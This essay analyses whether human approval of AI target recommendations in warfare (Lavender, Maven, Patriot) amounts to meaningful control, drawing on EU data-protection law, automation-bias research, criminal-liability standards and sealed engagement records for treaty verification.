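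Asking whether the human made a difference seems to address the critics' complaint directly, but it rarely distinguishes a real decision from a nominal one in a single approved strike, because the answer is nearly always no. Whether the officer studied the target for an hour or a second, the force would have struck the same one if the software's list had gone straight to the weapons. He might have changed the timing, but a careful approval of a sound target would otherwise look the same as a nominal one.

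Comparing strikes across a whole list, with and without reviewers, doesn't solve the problem. When reviewers can only approve or refuse, the two sets of strikes differ only by the refusals, so the comparison measures only the refusal rate. It would rank an officer who refuses targets at random above the careful reviewer in Case C.

A better test is whether the reviewer would have refused if the recommendation had been wrong. An officer who approves a strike on a real weapons store has made a real decision if he would have stopped it on seeing that the building held flour instead. Nobody can check this directly for a past strike, but planting errors among the recommendations he reviews shows how often he refuses when he should.

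The EDPS report defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. By that standard, the reviewer in Case C makes a small but useful contribution. He prevents eight wrong strikes, but also about five right ones.

### Conditions for meaningful human control

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and has tried to say what it requires. Article 36 (2016) proposes four elements:

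- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it
- accurate information about the aim of the attack, the technology and the surroundings
- timely human judgement, with the possibility of intervening in time
- accountability, including for the people who produce the technology and the information.

These elements overlap with the criteria of time, evidence and authority, and add the age of the information. Article 36 points out that knowledge of the surroundings becomes less accurate over time. An officer might study a file carefully and still not know who has moved into the building since it was compiled.

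Article 36 also says that pressing "fire" on a computer's indication "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense, but it doesn't explain how to measure clarity. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), Article 36 turned the elements into questions for governments reviewing new weapons, such as whether a commander can understand the place where the force will strike. It asked for performance data from sufficiently realistic tests, and acknowledged that its questions draw no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control.

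Another difficulty from the Geneva talks is that some drafts seemed to leave out software that isn't part of a weapon. The 2017 paper helps with this. Article 36 argues that if a drone starts taking its targets from a separate computer system, governments should review the two together. They would then have to examine the role of the officer between them.

Amoroso and colleagues apply the idea of meaningful control directly to decision-support systems, though they accept that such systems differ from autonomous weapons. They argue that a rule requiring human control is not redundant even where a human always takes the final decision, because the human is there as a fail-safe, to catch errors the system can't correct itself. If time pressure and incentives prevent the human from doing that, the result is a "procedural façade of control".

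Their condition is that decision-makers must be in a position to do four things. In the warehouse example, the officer would have to be able to:

- check whether the software has identified the crates correctly
- form a considered judgment about its recommendation
- assess what a strike would do to the people nearby
- set the software's advice aside.

To make this possible, they want interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions or warn users when they are probably relying too much on the system. They also want a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in how to question the system's output as well as how to follow procedure.

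All of this concerns what the officer is able to do, so a capable officer who isn't paying attention could meet the condition. Planting errors for him to catch would show whether he actually works as a fail-safe, though Amoroso and colleagues don't propose this.

They would also extend the requirement of meaningful control to decision support, ideally in a treaty and otherwise in national doctrine and military manuals, without reclassifying the software as autonomous. This would address most of the critics' practical complaint without relying on the disputed final step of their argument, that a system counts as autonomous if its human does not affect the outcome.

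### Token involvement in European law

European data-protection law already disregards some human approvals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on every automated decision.

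Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer's output without any real influence on the result. To count as human involvement, the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Dutch data-protection authority's consultation paper, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), likewise treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. It applies this reading to the EU's Law Enforcement Directive as well as the GDPR, so it also covers the police. Under the authority's final guidance, from July 2025, reviewers should consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper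 on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

This is close to what the critics want for weapons. Regulators look at what the person contributed, and a signature alone doesn't settle how the law classifies the decision. But the guidance relies mainly on authority, competence and evidence, so it has the same trouble with a capable reviewer who doesn't examine the case.

The EDPS wants organisations to presume that a system is operating autonomously, and to apply effective oversight, where operators rely heavily on its recommendations. This would let them act without proof about each reviewer. The EDPS says it isn't claiming that recommendation systems are automated decision-makers. An armed force could adopt a similar presumption and drop it for units that are good at catching errors planted to test them.

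### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, approached the question differently in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

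The court ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, even though it was the bank that formally refused the loan.

The judges worried that SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions if its score counted only as preparation. The bank might be subject to those rules, but it generally lacked the information to explain the score to the applicant. Israeli commanders may have been in a similar position if, as former officials told the Washington Post, their reports didn't mention when a finding came from an algorithm.

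According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The court didn't have to ask how carefully bank staff thought about each applicant. The same score could presumably be only advice to a bank that often departed from it.

By this reasoning, a targeting system's recommendation would count as the decision if officers nearly always followed it, even if a separate aircraft dropped the bomb. Lavender's listing of a person could count as the decision if the only remaining check was whether the target was male.

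But the reasoning depends on a rate of agreement, so it has the same weakness as counting refusals. The careful reviewer in Case C approves 98.7% of recommendations, which is also "almost all". A court could conclude that the software had made the decision, although he catches four out of five errors. That conclusion may still be sensible for a loan applicant, because even a careful banker can't explain a secret score, but as a test of nominal approval the reasoning would wrongly classify this reviewer's decisions as nominal.

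National Law Review reports that the court left it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, where the case began, to decide whether German law contained a valid exception to the ban. The ruling interprets the GDPR as it stood in December 2023, and later judgments or amendments may have changed its scope.

The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk AI to have the necessary competence, training and authority (*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*). In a resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international forum of data-protection authorities, warned of significant harm to people's rights when decisions involving AI lack meaningful human oversight.

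### What does not carry over to war

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act governs how armed forces choose targets, so they can serve only as models. Two of their ideas transfer easily to targeting. A signature may not amount to a real decision, and a recommendation can determine the outcome before anyone signs. But much of what makes the rules work for loans does not transfer.

OQ knew that a lender had turned her down, and she could complain to a regulator and then to a court. People on a target list normally don't know that they are on it, and military secrecy would keep most of the evidence from a court. The GDPR's main remedies would also come too late, because a strike, unlike a refused loan, can't be reconsidered once it has happened. Where the GDPR permits an automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the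 result.

The GDPR's exceptions also fit war badly. It allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Only legal authorisation has an obvious military equivalent, and the state that wants to use the software would be writing its own exception.

Article 22 also protects individuals from decisions about them. Lavender resembles SCHUFA fairly closely because it reportedly used scores and a threshold. The comparison doesn't fit a system that recommends warehouses or missile launchers, because such a system doesn't assess the people there, although a strike may kill them.

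Finally, a lender that can't show meaningful review can stop using the score until it has trained its staff, though applicants will wait longer for their loans. A force defending a city from rockets may not be able to stop using its software, because people may die if it finds the launchers too late. A rule that presumes a decision was automated would have to allow for that.

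## Can a test of the human's actual role be applied and verified?

A government might be able to find out which of its own officers merely sign what the software proposes. Under a treaty, other states would also have to check its findings without seeing the target lists. Some objections to an actual-role test are about whether a government can apply it at all, and others are about whether it can prove the result to outsiders.

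### Where to draw the line

Human involvement is a matter of degree, and nothing marks the point where a person stops deciding. One officer investigates a warehouse for a week and another clicks without looking, but many others glance at the footage, read half the file or check only the targets that seem odd.

Even Gubrud and Altmann (2013), who support a ban on autonomous weapons, acknowledge "the challenges in drawing a clear line across a complicated space of possibilities" in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They ask whether the Pentagon's requirement that an operator "select" a target means he has to move a cursor over it, or whether he can just say "Go" if there is only one.

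People who draft treaties also have to choose which stage of targeting must involve a human. *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy* (Welsh, 2019) offers two versions of a possible treaty protocol. One requires a human in the loop between selecting a target and attacking it. The other widens the loop to include defining the classes of target. A commander in Gaza who decided what rating made someone a target might count as the human in the loop under the second version but not the first.

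Without a natural threshold, any definition will be somewhat arbitrary, but it is still possible to write one, as laws often set limits of this kind. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly different from driving at 50, but a speed limit still works. States could set a minimum catch rate in the same way. Some cases would be clear wherever they set it, such as an officer who can see only the label "weapons store".

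States could avoid measuring attention by classifying weapons according to the functions they perform. Gubrud and Altmann suggest counting a weapon as autonomous if it performs any one of several functions by itself, including identifying, grouping and prioritising targets, and as fully autonomous if it performs them all. That test is much easier to apply, but its result is the same whether the human reviewer is careful or careless. They would also require commanders to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". Few officers who use Maven could meet that condition, since Maven exists to assess the data for them.

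### The same software in a quiet week and a busy one

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, compares the two. An autonomous weapon works only in the attack phase, while decision-support software can help throughout, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software does harm only if a person accepts and acts on it.

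Blanchard and Bruun accept that this difference can disappear. They write that, at worst, forces use decision-support systems as "de facto AWS" (autonomous weapon systems), with an operator who passively approves what the software recommends. They also explain why such use is hard to write into a definition. What a system does depends on the product itself, its configuration, the rules of engagement and the orders its users receive. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to fire and an automatic mode in which the system fires by itself.

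A single order can switch a Patriot from requiring human action to fire to firing automatically. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes how this happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. An officer later ordered launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the order triggered an automatic engagement and the Patriot shot down an American F/A-18.

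An engineer can find the Patriot's automatic mode by inspecting the system, but can't tell from inspecting recommendation software how busy its users will be. Nobody could therefore know before delivery how to classify the software under the actual-role test. Since the Pentagon has to decide before development whether a weapon needs special approval, the test fails as a way of classifying products.

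Blanchard and Bruun's reply is to look at how forces use a system. They suggest that the categories may have to be "dynamic or use-case specific", and they point to three things that regulators could examine:

- the conditions in which the system operates, such as how many civilians are nearby
- its technical connections, such as a direct link to a weapon
- the rules on who can authorise its use, and with how much automation.

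A force can plan most of these in advance. It could limit the number of targets each reviewer handles in a shift and stop nominating new ones when the reviewers reach the limit. Many countries regulate lorry drivers in a similar way, requiring them to rest after a set number of hours at the wheel. These rules apply to the driver and don't reclassify the lorry as driverless when the driver is tired. If states regulate targeting in this way, they impose a duty on the users and no longer need to call the software autonomous.

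States may already have a procedure for checking such plans before a war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far this requirement covers decision-support software. The ICRC argues that it covers software built into weapon platforms, which the ICRC treats as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use weapons, which it treats as a method.

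If the ICRC is right, lawyers could review the software together with the planned staffing and the maximum number of targets per shift. A force that later doubled the number of targets would be using a method that nobody had reviewed.

### Unchecked human work

Commanders also sign human analysts' work without checking it. The 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade began with one officer's estimate, which the official reviewers never questioned. A critic of the test could argue that if an unchecked approval means the software made the decision, then a commander who signs a trusted analyst's file without checking it hasn't decided anything either. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with aircraft, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-trained human.

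Other experiments suggest that machines have more influence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players judged from a stranger's record whether he would cooperate, then decided, with or without advice, whether to cooperate with him. Among those who thought he was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did when an "AI" encouraged it. The researchers found no significant effect when they attributed the advice to an expert.

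Jovchevski and colleagues also describe a 1992 flight simulation by Mosier and colleagues, in which a faulty automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who had a traditional checklist. Neither experiment resembles a targeting cell, and the flight simulation compared two kinds of checklist rather than automated advice with a colleague's.

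A better reply is that a definition of autonomy can reasonably treat a commander's signing an analyst's file unread differently from his signing a software recommendation unread, whichever source people trust more. The analyst has judged that the building is a weapons store, and an investigator can ask her why. If the commander signs the software's recommendation unread, nobody has made that judgement about that building.

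The duty to check a file should be the same whether a person or a program produced it, because a wrong strike approved without reading the file does the same harm either way.

### Trusting an accurate machine

If software misidentifies one target in 1,000 and a careful reviewer misidentifies 50, it is hard to see why the reviewer should overrule the software. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they can't verify, or couldn't verify in a reasonable time. Human intervention may then even be undesirable.

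They object to two narrower kinds of behaviour. In weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, a person follows the machine without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. The officer does this if he never opens the footage of the warehouse. In strong automation bias, the person considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway, as the officer does if he notices the sacks of flour but still trusts the label.

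Evidence counts as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction without unreasonable effort, so Jovchevski and colleagues don't regard the reported approvals of Lavender's names as automation bias. They argue that if the officers had no time to verify anything, the killings resulted from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, which puts the blame mainly on whoever organised the work.

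They use an imagined loan officer to show that trust can be excessive even in someone unsure of his own judgement. He considers an applicant creditworthy, but an AI rates her as high-risk. He knows that the AI's data contain too few people with irregular incomes like hers, yet he defers to it because it has usually been right. His general experience of the AI doesn't justify trusting it in a case where he knows it is weak.

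A targeting officer could make the same mistake, because a system's good results in one war are poor evidence of its accuracy in the next. According to ARI, Maven's developers at first trained its image recognition mainly on pictures of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine in 2022 until they added satellite images from there.

Jovchevski and colleagues are less convincing when they infer excessive trust from outcomes. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, participants gave up a correct estimate after wrong AI advice in 38 cases, which Jovchevski and colleagues count as strong automation bias. But anyone who sensibly relies on a machine that is right 95% of the time will sometimes follow wrong advice. To show that participants trusted the AI too much, researchers would have to compare how often they followed its advice when it was right and when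 it was wrong.

Accuracy also has no bearing on who made the decision. A weapon that selected its own targets and never made a mistake would still be autonomous. The objection is therefore to the idea that autonomous strikes are worse, not to the definition. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that people who take high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgement, and that strong automation bias compromises that judgement. Someone who cares only about the number of wrong strikes has little reason to accept this moral claim.

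### Existing law and careless approvals

International humanitarian law still applies to strikes outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, as France pointed out in Geneva, so a new definition may add little. Human Rights Watch, for example, could treat the strike on the school in Minab as a failure of precautions without first determining what Maven had done.

The law is weaker when it comes to punishing individuals. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, imagines a drone that identifies a vehicle as military and asks its operator for permission to fire. He grants it, and the vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. Whether he has committed a war crime depends largely on which mental element the law requires:

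| Standard | What a prosecutor must show | An operator who honestly believed the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (International Criminal Court) | He knew that the target was civilian and meant to attack it | Not guilty, even if his belief was unreasonable |
| Recklessness (the Yugoslavia tribunal) | He foresaw that the target might be civilian and accepted the risk | Guilty only if he had foreseen that risk |
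| Negligence (possible in national law) | A reasonable person would have noticed the risk | May be guilty |
| Strict liability (an option for lawmakers) | He carried out the prohibited act | Guilty |

The first row reflects the defence of mistake of fact. At the International Criminal Court, an honest mistake is enough to exclude intent, though a very unreasonable one may suggest that the operator is lying. One scholar has proposed treating people as knowing the truth if they strongly suspect it and avoid finding out, which is called wilful blindness. The court had not endorsed that reading when Coco wrote, and he doubts that the reading would establish the missing intent.

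The crime of causing clearly excessive civilian harm has a similar gap. Prosecutors must show that the attacker himself judged the harm excessive, and an operator who relied on the machine probably did not make that judgement.

Prosecuting the commander may not work either. Commanders are normally responsible for crimes their subordinates commit, and if the operators lacked the required intent, they may have committed no crime. A commander who releases a list knowing that one name in ten is wrong has at least foreseen the risk, which could matter under a recklessness standard. But knowing that some names are wrong differs from knowing that a particular man is a civilian.

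Calling the software autonomous wouldn't close these gaps, because the same requirement of intent is an obstacle with autonomous weapons, the subject of Coco's article. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a negligence or strict-liability offence, perhaps with lighter sentences than for deliberate crimes. He also cites early evidence that accountability makes people less prone to automation bias, but notes that researchers dispute it.

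### What an inspector could see

Nobody can observe attention directly. An inspector who watches an officer look at a screen for ten minutes can't tell whether he is studying the target or thinking about something else.

Güneysu (2024), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Automation Bias*, doubts that supervision can be made to work. He argues that there is no real human control when a supervisor merely accepts a machine's answers, and he favours a ban or comprehensive restraint over relying on supervision. But he adopts the American definition of autonomous weapons, which covers only systems that operate without further human intervention. A ban using that definition would cover recommendation software only if states first agreed that nominal approval does not count as intervention.

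A ban would also be hard to verify. Gubrud and Altmann warn that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They call it "virtually impossible" to verify that a program has no autonomous option, and they expect states to reject such intrusive inspections anyway.

Gubrud (2014) reaches a different conclusion from Güneysu's in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann. Verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, but verifying a requirement for human control over each use of force may be possible. Inspectors would examine records of attacks rather than the software's hidden abilities.

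Outsiders currently have little to examine. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks. States also have real reasons for secrecy, because a targeting record can reveal what a force's sensors can see and which of its sources are still providing information.

### Sealed engagement records

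Gubrud and Altmann propose a system that would let states keep their records secret but make them hard to alter later. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator's console records what he saw, his hands on the controls, the commands he gave, and codes that identify him and his commander.
2. The state keeps the part of this recording that ends with the commands to select and attack the target.
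3. A device called a glass box, whose design is public, stores the time of the attack command and a hash of the recording. A hash is a code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different code.
4. A second glass box, on the weapon, receives the hash and time from the console and logs when the weapon fires. If it fired before the operator gave the command, the command didn't cause the attack.
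5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the operation. After a suspicious strike they can ask for the recording and check that it matches.

This largely answers the objection that states could falsify their logs. A state that edited a recording after hitting a school would no longer have a file that matched the hash. It could still withhold the recording or claim to have lost it, but inspectors would know it had existed.

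Gubrud suggests that inspectors might also examine some records at random. If one strike in ten had no human command, a random sample of 30 records would include at least one such strike about 96% of the time.

The hash can't show whether the original recording was misleading. A state could have someone sit at the console and press a button while software chose the targets, and the file would still match its hash. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, and they present their scheme as a conceptual sketch.

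Even an authentic recording may show only nominal approval. If an officer approves a target after one second, the recording proves that a human gave the command, which is what the scheme sets out to verify. The recording could still expose extreme cases, such as an approval given before the footage had loaded.

The scheme is also poorly suited to software that recommends targets. It covers remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons and records the moments just before an attack. An analyst may have approved a name from Lavender days earlier at another desk, and a crewed aircraft might carry no glass box. States would also have to seal the record of each approval and link it to the later strike. That seems technically possible, but it would cover much more of a force's intelligence work, which states would be even less willing to open to inspection.

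### Delays and staffing figures

A minimum delay is much easier to check. ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react at once.

According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and they gain little after about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, an officer may have to find out who lives in a building.

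An officer can also wait five seconds without thinking. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name would have met ARI's minimum four times over. ARI concedes that operators need not only time but also training, a clear display of the machine's reasons and commanders who expect them to question it. Its rule could stop a weapon from firing before anyone had a chance to react, but it wouldn't make approval of a target list less nominal.

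States could instead adapt the presumption that the EDPS suggests for civilian systems, and treat approvals as nominal when a force has too few reviewers for the number of targets. The rule might apply when the average review time fell below 30 minutes, unless the force could show that its reviewers caught planted errors or had studied the targets before the war. The force would have to produce this evidence, and nobody would have to observe whether reviewers were paying attention.

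A foreign inspector would have trouble checking compliance with such a rule. At 500 targets a day, the upper end of one estimate for the later campaign against Iran, reviewing each target for 30 minutes would take 250 hours. Twenty-one people on 12-hour shifts could do it, and any large armed force could claim to have 21 reviewers. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of strikes from satellite images and news reports, but they can't count the reviewers.

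The presumption would work better inside a government. A defence ministry's inspectors could check the rosters, the number of rejected targets and whether each reviewer had other duties. They could also plant errors in the target list, which no state would allow a foreign inspector to do.

### Review after the strike

After a strike, investigators can learn things the officer didn't know, such as who was in the building, and compare them with what he had on his screen and how long he looked at it. Blanchard and Bruun note that states discussing autonomous weapons already broadly agree on measures such as audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents, and that these would suit decision-support systems too.

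Good records matter because accounts differ even about well-studied incidents. Coco writes that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, while ARI says less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact. The two figures may measure different intervals, but a sealed log would show when the warning appeared and when somebody acted on it.

Coco suggests that the law could also require operators to explain in full why they approved a machine's choice of target. If operators had to write their reasons before the strike, and the force sealed those reasons with the footage, an investigator could compare the two. "Rockets visible on the loading ramp" would be damning if the footage showed flour sacks. But at five minutes each, 1,000 explanations would take about 83 hours, and hurried operators would probably start to copy and paste them.

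One wrong strike is rarely enough to show that an approval was nominal, because careful reviewers make mistakes too. Investigators would also need the approving officer's other decisions from that shift. A mistake by an officer who approved 200 targets in an hour and rejected none would be stronger evidence of nominal approval than the only error in a week of slow work. A review that begins with civilian deaths will also miss careless approvals of targets that happened to be right.

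The armed force usually controls the evidence, as the Pentagon does for Minab. Sealed records would help an independent investigator, but a government could still decline to appoint one.

### What the objections defeat

The objections do different amounts of damage to a definition, to treaty verification and to a duty on users:

| Objection | Definition based on the actual role | Verification by other states | Duty on users to check |
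|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement is a matter of degree | Survives with a partly arbitrary line | Harder in borderline cases | Survives |
| The class changes with the workload | Fails for products before use, but could still apply to past strikes | Harder, because inspectors need staffing records | Survives, and can include workload limits |
| People also sign human work unread | Survives | Unaffected | Should cover human work too |
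| The machine may be more accurate | Survives | Unaffected | May justify less checking where tests support it |
| Existing law already applies | Less necessary | Unaffected | Already exists in part |
| Attention is invisible and records are secret | Survives, but is hard to apply to one strike | Fails for the quality of a decision | Survives, because a force can test its own staff |
| States can falsify logs | Survives | Sealed records help, but can't prevent staging | Survives, with independent oversight |
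| People can wait without thinking | Fails if time is the only criterion | A timer proves only the delay | Survives if the force also tests catch rates |

A definition could still apply to individual strikes afterwards, but that would be of limited use. Most rules for autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's requirement for special approval, apply before a force uses the weapon. After a strike, a court or an inquiry would normally ask whether the officer had taken feasible precautions, and it could answer that without deciding whether the strike was autonomous.

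A duty on users avoids most of these problems because it applies to people and working conditions that the force already controls. Commanders can limit the number of targets, give reviewers evidence from outside the software, and plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Other states would still have to take much of this on trust. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that governments consider separate international talks on decision-support systems, where states could agree on such a duty without first agreeing that the software is a weapon.
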